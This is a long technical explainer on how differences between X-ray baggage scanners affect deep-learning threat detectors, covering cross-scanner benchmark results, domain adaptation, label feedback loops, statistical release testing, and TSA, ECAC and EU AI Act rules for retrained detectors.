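How dark a steel kitchen knife looks in a scan depends on the X-ray energy. Based on standard attenuation values for iron, a 2 mm thick blade lying flat lets through 15 per cent of X-rays at 60 kiloelectronvolts (keV), 39 per cent at 80 keV and 56 per cent at 100 keV. Real scanners emit a range of energies. The Rapiscan 620DV, which Liang and colleagues used, has a 160-kilovolt X-ray tube, so its X-rays have at most 160 keV, and most have much less.

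X-ray energy also affects the colours in the image. Iron attenuates X-rays 3.2 times as strongly at 60 keV as at 100 keV, but only 2.0 times as strongly at 60 keV as at 80 keV. Each manufacturer has its own table for turning such measurements into colours. Most machines would show the steel blade as blue, though the shade varies, and an aluminium handle close to the boundary between two colours could be green on one machine and blue on another.

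The scanner's sensors determine how much detail the image contains. A 20 cm knife is 200 pixels long at one pixel per millimetre, but only 120 at 0.6 pixels per millimetre. Sensors also differ in noise. X-rays arrive at random, so the number a pixel records typically varies by about 10 per cent if it records 100, and by 5 per cent if it records 400. Few X-rays get through a dense laptop, so a thin edge that darkens the pixels behind it by 5 per cent might be visible on one scanner and lost in the noise on another.

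In most baggage scanners the beam fans out, so objects near the X-ray source look larger. If the sensors are 100 cm from the source, a knife 80 cm from the source appears 1.25 times its real size across the belt, and one 50 cm away appears twice its real size. The image is not magnified along the belt, so the knife's proportions change too. A scanner enlarges objects at the bottom of a bag most if its source is below the belt, and objects at the top most if its source is above.

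The number and angle of the views determine whether the blade looks like a blade. Edge-on, it appears as a dark line 2 mm wide. The 620DV takes two nearly perpendicular views, so if a blade lies along the belt and is edge-on in one view, it is roughly face-on in the other. But both beams cross the belt at right angles to its direction of travel, so a blade standing upright across the belt is edge-on in both views.

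The scanner's software sharpens edges, removes noise and adjusts contrast, so an update can change the image even when the hardware stays the same. Wear changes the image gradually. If an ageing tube emits half as many X-rays, the scanner can correct the brightness by comparing each image with a scan of an empty belt, but the relative noise still rises by about 40 per cent. A dead sensor leaves a stripe along the direction of travel.

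### From flat images to CT

Moving from flat images to CT changes the detector's task from separating overlapping objects to finding a shape in three dimensions.

CT images also vary between machines. If the scanner divides the bag into cubes 1 mm across, the 2 mm blade fills two layers of them. With 4 mm cubes, it fills only half the thickness of one layer, so its measured attenuation falls by about half and steel can resemble a lighter material. Dense metal also causes streaks, which vary with the software that reconstructs the volume.

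Labels from older scanners do not transfer easily to CT. A box drawn around a knife on a flat image does not show how deep the knife is in the bag. Two perpendicular views can narrow down the depth if someone matches the boxes, but they still do not provide a CT image to train on. Converting CT scans to flat images works better. Adding up the attenuation along lines through a CT volume produces an artificial flat image, which engineers could use to train detectors for lanes that still have older scanners.

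Scores from two-dimensional and three-dimensional detectors are not comparable. If a predicted box is the right size but is shifted by 10 per cent of its length along each axis, its intersection over union is 0.68 in two dimensions and 0.57 in three. Officer labels will also have different errors, because an officer who can rotate the image of a bag should find some knives that other objects would have hidden in a flat image.

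The losses below were all measured between scanners that produce flat images. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) reports that these scanners are still the most common kind in use.

### How much performance detectors lose

In an early test, detectors lost almost no accuracy on images from a different scanner. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) trained detectors separately on staged carry-on bags from a Smiths scanner and subway baggage from a Nuctech scanner, then tested each detector on both sets. The table shows their best detector's mAP for guns and knives.

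| Training images | Tested on Smiths | Tested on Nuctech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smiths | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Nuctech | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The detector trained on Nuctech images did better on the Smiths images than the one trained on Smiths images. Two other types of detector lost only between 0.03 and 0.06 when the scanner changed.

In the same paper, Gaus and colleagues tested whether L-shaped pieces of metal would fool the detectors. They used a third scanner, made by Gilardoni, to produce 200 images of lookalikes and 200 of real guns and knives. The best detector had found at least 99.8 per cent of the threats on the scanner it was trained for. On the Gilardoni it found 81 per cent after training on Smiths images and 64 per cent after training on Nuctech images. These percentages count only real threats, so the lookalikes can't explain the misses, but the bags may have been harder to screen.

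Results can also differ sharply between two scanners that a detector wasn't trained on. Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon (2021), in *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, trained detectors on Gilardoni images of six everyday objects, then tested them for laptop detection on 488 images from a Smiths scanner and 107 from a Rapiscan. The table gives one detector's average precision for laptops, using the stricter measure that averages over several overlap thresholds.

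| Training images | Gilardoni | Smiths | Rapiscan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour only | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.476 |
| Colour and raw energy data | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.611 |

Using only colour images, the detector scored as well on the Smiths scanner as on its own scanner, the Gilardoni, but lost more than a third of its score on the Rapiscan. A different detector with the same score on the Gilardoni fell to 0.633 on the Smiths and 0.344 on the Rapiscan, so the loss depends on the detector as well as the scanner.

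The raw energy data helped even though all the test images from the new scanners were in colour. Bhowmik and colleagues think the extra variety in training led the detectors to learn more general features. That supports the earlier advice to log the scanner's raw data. But a laptop is large and easy to recognise, so these results don't show how well the method would work for knives.

### Three scanners and six pairs

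The standard public test is the Endogenous Domain Shift (EDS) dataset, which Tao and colleagues built from 14,219 images taken on three X-ray machines. It has 31,654 labelled objects in ten everyday categories, including knives, scissors, lighters, power banks and laptops. Researchers packed the bags themselves. Users train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six train-test pairs.

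Cani and colleagues ran ten detectors on all six pairs without adapting them to the new scanner. Average mAP at a minimum overlap of 0.5 ranged from 0.42 to 0.65. The table shows results for YOLOv8, a fast and widely used detector, and Co-DETR, the best performer.

| Trained on | Tested on | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | 0.482 | 0.557 |
| Scanner 2 | Scanner 1 | 0.454 | 0.572 |
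| Scanner 1 | Scanner 3 | 0.555 | 0.680 |
| Scanner 3 | Scanner 1 | 0.587 | 0.692 |
| Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 | 0.619 | 0.702 |
| Scanner 3 | Scanner 2 | 0.590 | 0.701 |

For all ten detectors, the two lowest scores came from the pairs that combined scanners 1 and 2. Object size may partly explain this. On scanner 1, 73 per cent of the labelled objects cover more than 96 × 96 pixels, compared with 54 per cent on scanner 3 and 29 per cent on scanner 2. If differences in size explain much of the loss, rescaling the new scanner's images before they reach the detector would be an easy first remedy. Cani and colleagues did not test this.

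Co-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another, and Cani and colleagues suggest that this helps it cope with new scanners. It took 187 milliseconds per image on their hardware, compared with 7.5 for YOLOv8. That delay hardly matters at a checkpoint where an officer takes five seconds or more, though they call it laggy. Three detectors with extra components designed for X-ray images did worst, scoring 0.10 to 0.13 below the plain YOLOv8 on average.

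These scores do not show how much the change of scanner reduced performance, because Cani and colleagues report no EDS results for detectors trained and tested on the same machine. If scanner 2's images are harder, a detector trained on them would score poorly there too. Gaus and colleagues did compare same-scanner and cross-scanner results.

*OneFocus* tests how well models locate objects in a different collection of X-ray images from the one they trained on. The model from *STING-BEE* scored 46.5 out of 100 when it trained on the collection used for the test and 38.8 when it trained on a different one. The *OneFocus* model scored 43.1 without training on the test collection. The collections differ in their bags and objects as well as their scanners, so the scanners may account for only part of the *STING-BEE* model's 7.7-point drop.

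### A causal method with doubtful evidence

In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a detector not to rely on how a particular scanner's images look. Their training method penalises the detector if it could do better with different settings for different groups of images, which pushes it towards features that work in every group. They had no record of which scanner produced each image, so they sorted the images into five groups by background as stand-ins for scanners. An agency that keeps this record could group images by scanner instead.

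The detector's reported mAP was 0.939 on SIXray, the collection it was trained on, and 0.885 on OPIXray and 0.817 on HiXray without further training. The HiXray result is hard to believe. HiXray's categories include phones, chargers, water and cosmetics, while SIXray's are guns, knives and hand tools, and the paper does not explain how a detector trained on SIXray's categories could identify HiXray's. Yet 0.817 is within the range of 0.81 to 0.86 that Cani and colleagues got from detectors trained on HiXray itself.

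The score on the stricter mAP dropped from 0.80 on SIXray to 0.42 on OPIXray, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to distortions from the scanner. But the detectors that Cani and colleagues trained on OPIXray also scored only 0.34 to 0.43 on that measure, so OPIXray is probably just a harder test. The penalty improved results on SIXray, but Hossain and colleagues don't reliably measure how well the method works on a new scanner.

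### How domain adaptation works

*Domain adaptation* adjusts a detector to a new kind of image, usually without labels for the new images. At a checkpoint, the old scanner would supply labelled images and the new one unlabelled images. One approach is adversarial training, which Sigman and colleagues used to make staged and everyday bags harder to tell apart. The other main approach uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student, and *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes the standard version:

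1. Engineers train a detector on labelled images from the old scanner, then copy it to make the teacher. The original becomes the student.
2. They take an unlabelled image from the new scanner and make two versions. The teacher gets one with simple changes, such as a crop or a flip. The student gets one with blur, altered colours or blanked-out patches.
3. The teacher marks objects in its version. The training program keeps the marks with scores above a threshold and uses them as *pseudo-labels*, which are labels from a model instead of a person.
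4. The program penalises the student for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels. The student has the harder version of the image, so it has to learn features that survive changes in colour and sharpness.
5. The student also continues to train on labelled images from the old scanner.
6. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and the cycle repeats.

The last step is a running average:

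new teacher weights = α × old teacher weights + (1 − α) × student weights

If α is 0.999, only a thousandth of each new value comes from the student, so the teacher changes slowly and one bad batch of images has little effect on its marks.

*ALDI-ray* applied a refined version, ALDI++, to EDS. ALDI++ starts by training on heavily altered images so that the first teacher works better on unfamiliar ones. It then uses equal numbers of images from both scanners and trains the student to match all of the teacher's scores, without a threshold. The table shows results for an older type of network before and after adaptation, and for a newer transformer after adaptation.

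| Trained on → tested on | Older network, unadapted | Older network, adapted | Transformer, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 → 2 | 0.309 | 0.477 | 0.615 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.352 | 0.527 | 0.689 |
| 1 → 3 | 0.420 | 0.597 | 0.761 |
| 3 → 1 | 0.461 | 0.645 | 0.773 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.458 | 0.611 | 0.794 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.411 | 0.526 | 0.719 |
| Average | 0.402 | 0.564 | 0.725 |

Adaptation raised the older network's average score by 0.16, but the true gain is uncertain because the paper's category scores average 0.496 before adaptation and 0.620 after, a gain of 0.12. Using the higher of the two starting averages and the lower of the two final ones gives a gain of only 0.07. The paper gives no unadapted score for the transformer, so its high average could come mostly from the better network rather than from adaptation. Co-DETR averaged 0.65 without adaptation, although ALDI-ray does not state clearly whether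 its scores use the same overlap rule.

The score for knives rose from 0.165 to 0.414, one of the largest improvements. Five earlier adaptation methods scored between 0.148 and 0.182 on knives. But 0.414 is still a poor score for a weapon, and the score for umbrellas fell from 0.852 to 0.771. ALDI-ray has no results for a detector trained on labeled images from the new scanner, so we can't tell how much of the lost performance adaptation recovered.

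### When the teacher is wrong

Pseudo-labels can reinforce the errors that adaptation is meant to correct. Suppose the new scanner's images contain 100 similar knives, and the teacher scores 40 of them above the threshold of 0.8. The other 60 get no box, so training treats them as background. With only 40 labelled as knives, the student tends towards a score of about 0.4 for all 100. The teacher is updated from the student, so it could eventually label none of them. Labelled knives from the old scanner counteract this, but only to the extent that knives look alike on both machines.

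Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. *Debiased Teacher for Day to Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) adds a separate step to correct it when adapting detectors from daytime to night-time photographs. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related problem in methods that adapt a model without its original training images: the model stays skewed towards its old data, and errors accumulate as it trains on its own labels. An agency that deletes old scans for privacy reasons would also have to adapt its detector without the original images.

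Training the student to copy the teacher's full scores, as ALDI++ does, makes the damage less abrupt. If the teacher gives a knife a score of 0.3, the student learns 0.3 instead of "background". But this training gives neither model any evidence that the object is a knife.

The EDS results probably also overstate what adaptation would achieve at a checkpoint. EDS images contain more than two labelled objects on average, so the teacher has many objects to find on the new scanner. In the million-bag example, 14,219 ordinary bags would contain about three threats. Adapting on those bags could teach the detector what clothes and laptops look like on the new machine, but hardly anything about guns. For that, the agency would have to send staged threats through the new scanner, and it could easily label those images because it would know what was in the bags.

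### Replacing a fleet in stages

Agencies rarely replace every scanner at once, so a detector may have to work on both old and new machines for several years. The simplest choice is to use the same detector on both without changing it. That would have worked for the Smiths and Nuctech scanners in the 2019 test, but not for the Rapiscan in the 2021 test. An agency could not have predicted this from the machines' names and specifications, so it has to test the detector on known threats in the new scanner first.

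Training a separate detector for each type of scanner avoids compromises between scanner types, but it leaves each detector with fewer examples of threats, which are already rare. In the million-bag example, officers found 160 threats. If a tenth of the lanes had new scanners, only about 16 of those threats would appear in the new scanners' images. Each detector would also need its own tests and release schedule.

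Adaptation needs no new bounding boxes and is useful while labels are scarce, but the agency still needs labelled scans to check whether it worked. Collecting labelled scans is the most reliable option. *XSeg* describes retraining for different scanners as costly, but an agency needs only one collection for each model of scanner, not for each machine, and it can start from its existing detector. At Liang and colleagues' pace, 3,000 staged images would take just under 90 hours. Since there is little evidence that adaptation works for weapons, collecting these images seems a better first step than developing an elaborate adaptation method.

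Training on the new images alone would risk *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old ability because training changes the weights that ability depended on. Suppose retraining raises a detector's sensitivity on new scanners from 60 to 80 per cent but lowers it on old ones from 85 to 75 per cent. If a fifth of the bags pass through new scanners, overall sensitivity falls from 80 to 76 per cent. Retraining improves overall sensitivity only if more than a third of the bags pass through new scanners.

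ALDI-ray reports scores only for the new scanner, so it does not show whether adapted detectors got worse on the old one. Mixing old-scanner images into every training batch reduces that risk. The agency can also leave the previous version running on the old scanners, which takes little extra work because both versions already exist. It should still keep old-scanner images of every type of threat, including those that have not yet turned up on the new scanners. Otherwise, the detector could lose its ability to detect a rare weapon on both scanners.

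### When the scanner predicts the label

A detector can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the threat, as it might if CBP combined its older seizure images with portal images. The same can happen at airports if new machines go first to sites that search more bags.

Suppose two airports receive threats at the same rate. The one with new scanners searches many bags and finds 80 per cent of its threats, while the one with old scanners searches few and finds 20 per cent. Both label all their remaining bags "harmless". A detector trained on these labels then gives an object with a true 50 per cent chance of being a gun a probability of 40 per cent on the new scanner and 10 per cent on the old one. With an alarm threshold of 25 per cent, the object triggers an alarm only at the first airport. If officers search mainly after alarms, the next round of labels will widen the gap.

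Giving the detector each image's scanner as an input could help it interpret colours, but would also make it easier for the detector to learn to predict threats from the scanner rather than from the objects in the image. Adapting the detector to a new scanner does not correct wrong labels. If one scanner's images contain far more threats, methods that try to hide the scanner's identity can also make threats harder to distinguish from harmless objects.

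The agency can weaken the association by staging the same threats on both types of scanner, in the same proportion to harmless bags, and by searching bags at random at both airports, as described earlier. It can also avoid labeling unsearched bags "harmless". The general label-correction methods would need a separate error rate for each site, because a single average would leave the difference between the scanners in place.

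### Scanning the same bags on both machines

The clearest way to measure the effect of a scanner is to send the same bags through the old machine and the new one. Any change in the detector's marks must then come from the machine or from the way the bag lay on the belt. Gaus and colleagues compared airport bags with subway bags, so their results mix the effect of the scanner with that of the baggage. The three parts of EDS also date from different periods and contain different numbers of objects.

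Suppose an agency scans 300 bags with known threats on both machines.

| | Found on new scanner | Missed on new scanner |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Found on old scanner** | 210 | 45 |
| **Missed on old scanner** | 15 | 30 |

Sensitivity is 85 per cent on the old scanner and 75 per cent on the new one. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 5 points. If the agency had used a different set of 300 bags on each machine, the margin would have been about 6.4 points, and it would have needed nearly 500 bags per machine to match the precision of the paired test.

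The 45 bags in which the detector lost a threat are also the best evidence of the cause. If most of the knives in them appear much smaller on the new scanner, rescaling the images may help. If they appear the same size but in a different colour, engineers can adjust the colours or train on the raw energy data. If they appear edge-on, the detector may have too little information to find them, and only changing the number or angle of views would help.

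Bags and their contents shift between scans, and a small rotation can hide a blade. The agency should fix the contents in place with foam, scan each bag in several positions, and send some bags through the old scanner twice. If the detector's result changes for 20 bags between two passes through the old scanner, a similar number of changes between the old and new scanners is no evidence that the new scanner affects detection. Harmless bags need to go through the same scans, because a new scanner can also raise the false alarm rate.

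Paired scans can also be used for training. Staff know what each bag contains, so the labels don't depend on the teacher model's predictions or officers' judgments, but someone still has to draw new bounding boxes because the object's position and size differ between the images. Bags used for training can't also provide an independent test, so the agency should divide them into training and test groups before it starts, with different threat items in each. It also has to scan the bags while it still has a working old machine.

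## Testing a retrained detector before it goes into service

Scans that an agency has kept out of training can show whether a retrained detector is better than the one it would replace. A release test has six steps:

1. Freeze the new version, called the candidate.
2. Check where its training data came from.
3. Run it on a *sealed test set*, a collection of scans with known contents that nobody uses for training or tuning.
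4. Run the current detector on the same scans and compare the two.
5. Break the results down by threat, scanner and site.
6. Run the candidate on live traffic without showing officers its marks.

The agency should write down its pass marks before the third step, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the candidate scores.

### Freezing the candidate and tracing its data

Freezing covers everything that affects the marks, including the model's weights, the software that prepares each image and the alarm threshold. Engineers can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and anyone can recalculate it later to confirm that the scanners are running the version that passed. The threshold has to be included because label noise can lower a candidate's scores. Engineers should choose it using scans outside the sealed set.

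To trace the data, an auditor counts the training labels by source. The main sources are planted threats, full searches, partial searches and officers' decisions alone. The auditor also needs to know how many of those officers saw the detector's marks before deciding. A fall in the share of verified threat labels since the last round is a warning, because those labels limit the damage from the feedback loop.

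The same counts can help auditors detect sabotage. If a corrupt officer repeatedly cleared one smuggler's loads, each clearance would train the detector to ignore that type of concealment. An auditor who counts labels by officer and type of load has some chance of noticing the pattern.

The auditor must also check that the training data do not overlap with the test set. Removing identical images is not enough, because staged collections, such as the one by Liang and colleagues, contain many scans of the same bags and weapons. If one scan of a knife is in the training set and another is in the test set, the detector may recognise that knife and still miss others.

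### Why officers' labels can't grade the test

If a test set is labelled from officers' decisions, a detector scores better on it by repeating the officers' mistakes. Suppose the set contains 200 threats, of which officers found 160 and cleared the other 40, so those 40 are labelled "harmless". The table compares two candidate detectors.

| Candidate | Found among the officers' 160 | Found among the 40 they missed | True sensitivity | Sensitivity by officers' labels |
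|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 155 | 2 | 78.5% | 96.9% |
| B | 150 | 30 | 90.0% | 93.8% |

An agency that trusted these labels would release A, although B finds 23 more threats. It would also count 30 of B's correct alarms as false. A larger test set with the same kind of labels would make the agency more confident in the wrong choice. Retraining on officers' decisions tends to produce detectors like A, because the officers' blind spots affect both the training and test labels.

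The sealed test set needs staged bags. People who do not train the detector should pack them, keep the scans and run the test. The set should contain threat items that do not appear in any training image, harmless lookalikes such as hair dryers, and at least one type of threat that engineers left out of training.

Even a good sealed set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose engineers try 20 versions on the same 384 threat scans, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90 per cent. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 93 per cent on average. If the engineers release that version, they will report an improvement that does not exist. The keeper of the set should log every use, give the engineers as little detail as possible, and replace some of the scans regularly.

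### How many scans the test needs

The number of threat scans depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error m, at 95 per cent confidence,

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 scans (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). Estimating a sensitivity of 80 per cent equally precisely would take 683.

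Those numbers apply to each group the agency wants to judge separately. Ten threat types on three scanner models make 30 groups, which need about 11,500 scans. At Liang and colleagues' pace, staging and labelling them would take a little over 330 hours. That is a lot of work for one release, but the agency can reuse most of the scans for later ones.

The formula also assumes that the scans are independent. If the 384 scans show only 16 knives, 24 times each, the results for each knife will tend to agree. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, and the effective number of scans is

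n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of scans per item. With a correlation of 0.2, the 384 scans are worth only about 69 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 7. An agency with a fixed budget should therefore buy more knives and scan each one fewer times.

A detector that finds all 30 ceramic knives in a test could still miss about 10 per cent of them in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, an upper 95 per cent confidence limit that statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 scans without a miss, the limit is about 1 per cent.

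Measuring false alarms takes more scans but less work. The agency needs scans of about 7,300 harmless bags to estimate a 5 per cent false alarm rate to within half a percentage point. It can use scans of ordinary passengers' bags, because so few contain a threat that treating them all as harmless adds negligible error.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The current detector and the candidate should process the same scans, just as an agency changing scanners should run the same bags through both machines. Only the scans that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. In this invented test, each type of threat has 400 scans.

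| Threat | Current version finds | Candidate finds | Lost by candidate | Gained by candidate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pistols | 376 | 392 | 4 | 20 |
| Steel knives | 336 | 360 | 16 | 40 |
| Explosives | 320 | 352 | 14 | 46 |
| Ceramic knives | 240 | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| **All** | **1,272** | **1,304** | **94** | **126** |

Overall sensitivity rises from 79.5 to 81.5 per cent. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, looks at how the cases where the two versions disagree are split between them. If the versions were equally good, the 220 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 126 to 94 only about 4 per cent of the time. An agency that looked only at overall sensitivity would have good statistical grounds for releasing the candidate.

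But sensitivity to ceramic knives has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, a drop of 10 points with a margin of error of about 4 points. A split of 60 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Weighting the results to match real traffic could make the loss even harder to see. If only one threat in 20 were a ceramic knife and the other three types were equally common, the average would rise by about 5 points.

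The agency could reject the candidate, or it could run both versions and raise an alarm when either one flags an item. Together they would find 87 per cent of all threats and 65 per cent of the ceramic knives, more than either version alone. The false alarm rate would also be higher, and officers might respond by dismissing more alarms.

Finding no significant loss does not prove that there is none. Suppose the two versions are equally good and disagree on 10 per cent of scans. To have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of more than 3 points, the agency needs about 870 scans in the group, more than twice the 384 it needs to estimate one detector's sensitivity. It may have to accept a wider limit for rare weapons, and should set that limit in advance.

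Checking many groups creates the opposite problem, because some will show a loss by chance. If nothing has changed in any of 30 groups, there is still about a 53 per cent chance that at least one will show a loss that looks significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Repeating the test for that group on fresh scans will usually show whether the loss is real.

Staged scans normally come from one laboratory, so breaking results down by site takes some organising. An agency can send the same kit of threats and packed bags to each airport, so that the scans also reflect the wear and settings of the machines there. Each site should contribute its own harmless bags.

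### Running the candidate unseen

Next, the candidate runs on live traffic alongside the current detector. The system stores the candidate's marks but shows officers only those of the current detector. This *shadow running* can reveal crashes, slow processing and false alarms on kinds of bags missing from the staged tests. With 100,000 bags, it can measure a 5 per cent alarm rate with a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points.

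Sensitivity is much harder to measure by running both versions on the same bags, because threats are rare. Suppose that, out of a million bags, the current version alone flags 8,000 and the candidate alone flags 10,000. If officers already search every bag that the current version flags, a full comparison requires 10,000 extra searches, or more than 800 hours at five minutes each. Suppose the officers find ten threats among the candidate's bags and four among the current version's. If the two versions were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 18 per cent of the time, so even a million bags might not be enough to show which is better.

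Planted threats fill much of this gap, and they can also reveal a fault that a sealed set can miss. A detector that has learned to mark nothing in scans from real checkpoints, as Sigman and colleagues' apparently had, would still score very well on a mixture of staged scans and ordinary bags. Sending 300 known threats through working lanes would expose the fault, because those scans would show real weapons among ordinary luggage on a checkpoint conveyor belt.

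If only the hidden candidate detector flags a passenger's bag, staff should search the bag after the officer clears it, as in lanes without visible alarms.

Shadow running can't show how officers would respond to the candidate's alarms, or whether those alarms would distort the next round of labels. To measure these effects, the agency needs a trial that shows officers the alarms and includes planted threats.

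### TSA's testing strategy

TSA's most recent public account of how it plans to test AI detectors is in *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper dated 20 May 2026 that the United States submitted to a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The Transportation Security Laboratory, a US government test centre, is helping TSA and its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), check that detection algorithms work correctly and are reliable in real use.

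The strategy is still under development. TSA and DHS intend to check whether algorithms respond to actual threats rather than irrelevant details, and whether the training data cover a wide range of scenarios, materials and passengers. They also plan to use synthetic scans to test algorithms on unusual threats and conditions. The paper gives no test results, sample sizes or pass marks, and TSA does not explain how it would determine what an algorithm is responding to.

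One simple check is to count an alarm as a detection only if it marks the threat. If a detector raises alarms on 270 of 300 bags with guns, its sensitivity appears to be 90 per cent. If 30 of those alarms mark only a shoe or a charger, it has found 80 per cent of the guns.

Engineers can also replace each gun with a harmless object of similar size and density, leave everything else in place, and scan the bag again. Alarms should drop to roughly the normal false alarm rate. If the detector still flags 120 of the 300 bags, something other than the gun is triggering it, perhaps the way laboratory staff pack. A heat map can show which parts of an image most affected the score, but engineers have to interpret it, whereas replacing the gun tests the cause directly.

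### What synthetic scans can show

In 2026, DHS released a set of 250 synthetic carry-on scans, and it told FedScoop that such data would support the development, testing and evaluation of algorithms. The company Cignal made the set under a DHS contract, and scanner makers and other AI developers can request access through Cignal's website, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*.

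The set of 250 images is too small to decide whether a detector should be released. If every image contained a threat, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90 per cent would be 3.7 percentage points. If the images were divided equally among ten types of threat, there would be 25 of each type, and a detector that found all 25 could still miss about 11 per cent of threats of that type. Developers can use the set to check that their software reads the files and to look for obvious failures.

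Larger synthetic sets could be used to test one change at a time, which isn't possible with real bags. A simulator can rotate a knife one degree at a time while the rest of the bag stays the same, which would show the angle at which the detector stops finding it. It can also change the blade from steel to ceramic, or produce the same bag with and without an explosive, without anyone handling explosives. The labels are exact because the software placed every object.

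A simulator can't establish the detector's sensitivity at an airport, because it produces only the noise, streaks and clutter that its designers included and the threats they thought of. Even a realistic-looking image may be a poor substitute for a real one. Krofcheck and colleagues' projected targets, for example, did not improve detection in vehicle scans.

A test on synthetic images is more likely to mislead when the training images came from the same simulator, and TSA is exploring synthetic images for both training and testing. A retrained detector could learn the simulator's quirks and use them to find the threats in the test. Suppose the current version finds 85 per cent of threats in both synthetic and real bags. A version retrained on synthetic images might find 95 per cent of the synthetic threats but only 80 per cent of the real ones, so choosing by the synthetic test would put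 the worse detector into service.

An agency can check whether synthetic scans are a fair test by packing several hundred real bags, simulating the same bags, and running both versions of the detector on each set. If the versions rank in the same order on both sets for each type of threat, synthetic scans are useful for screening out weak candidates early. DHS and Cignal do not seem to have published such a comparison.

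### How US approval treats updates

TSA does not appear to have published a rule on how much of its testing a maker must repeat after retraining a detector. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Ortyl, an engineer at the scanner maker Leidos, writes that makers can refine the detection models in checked-baggage scanners "subject to regulatory approval" and calls for structured update procedures. This implies that makers can't release new versions freely, but it doesn't show which tests those versions must pass.

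American officials had to manage changes to approved detectors long before deep learning. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) set out a test protocol with two sets of standard bags. Testers would certify a detector on the primary set and also measure it on a secondary set, which they could then use for later checks. The same arrangement would suit retrained detectors, because using the secondary set for routine checks would keep the primary set out of routine use.

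### Retesting in Europe

In 2023, the European Commission amended the EU's detailed aviation security rules to cover *automated prohibited items detection systems* (APIDS). Explosives detectors recognise materials, while these newer systems use deep learning to recognise weapons and other objects partly by shape, as CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) explains.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, coordinates the laboratory tests. Its member states remain responsible for approving equipment, but equipment that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval. ECAC (2025) divides tests into three types:

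| Type of change | Test | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that ECAC has not tested | Full Test | A complete laboratory evaluation |
| Detection software only, such as a new algorithm | Simulator Re-Test | The new software processes raw data saved from an earlier Full Test |
| A change that does not affect detection | Configuration Change Management | Usually a review of documents |

ECAC does not mention retraining by name. But retraining changes a model's weights in order to change what the detector finds, so a retrained model should count as new detection software and need a Simulator Re-Test.

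ECAC's practice supports this reading. ECAC states on its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* page that each result is valid only for the listed configuration, and its lists give the exact algorithm version. In April, ECAC (2026) listed one algorithm version, 20-72-11, for a Smiths Detection CT scanner. By 28 July, ECAC (2026) had added a second version, 20-78-41, with a new date that lacked the code "CC", which ECAC uses to mark changes that do not affect detection. A passed retest would produce an entry like this, but ECAC does not state what changed in the software or which test it ran.

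The document route is for changes like the one Smiths made when it introduced a lighter model of a scanner, with the same detection algorithms. A German test centre reviewed the company's evidence, and ECAC extended the existing results to the new model without another detection test (ECAC 2022, letter to Smiths).

A Simulator Re-Test resembles a sealed test. The raw data must come from identical hardware and the same testing method, so a new version is tested on the same scans as an earlier one. The maker's staff can't attend a test, and they hear the provisional results afterwards in a conversation that uses code names for the threats. The performance requirements are classified.

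A Simulator Re-Test replays real scans rather than creating synthetic bags, so it can't include a weapon that nobody scanned in the original Full Test. ECAC also warns that missing data or errors in the simulator can affect the results. Software that meets the standard passes even if it performs worse than its predecessor. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, to take an invented figure, a detector that fell from 92 to 83 per cent would still pass. The agency buying the update should therefore run its own paired comparison of the old and new versions.

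ECAC's timetable suits occasional releases. Its management group usually considers requests in March, June and October, though it can make exceptions, and members get at least 15 days to endorse a report. A retest costs €3,253 in administrative fees, plus whatever the test centre charges. Monthly retraining would be hard to fit into this process, and a detector that updated itself continuously would soon differ from the version on the list.

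These tests take place only in laboratories, and screening may soon depend on them more. Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that its result "clears the way for alarm-only screening", in which officers view only the images that trigger an alarm. If a retrained version then can no longer find a certain knife, no officer will look at the images it fails to flag. The agency would also lose the officers' decisions on those bags, the main source of labels for threats that the detector misses.

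### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn in use to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

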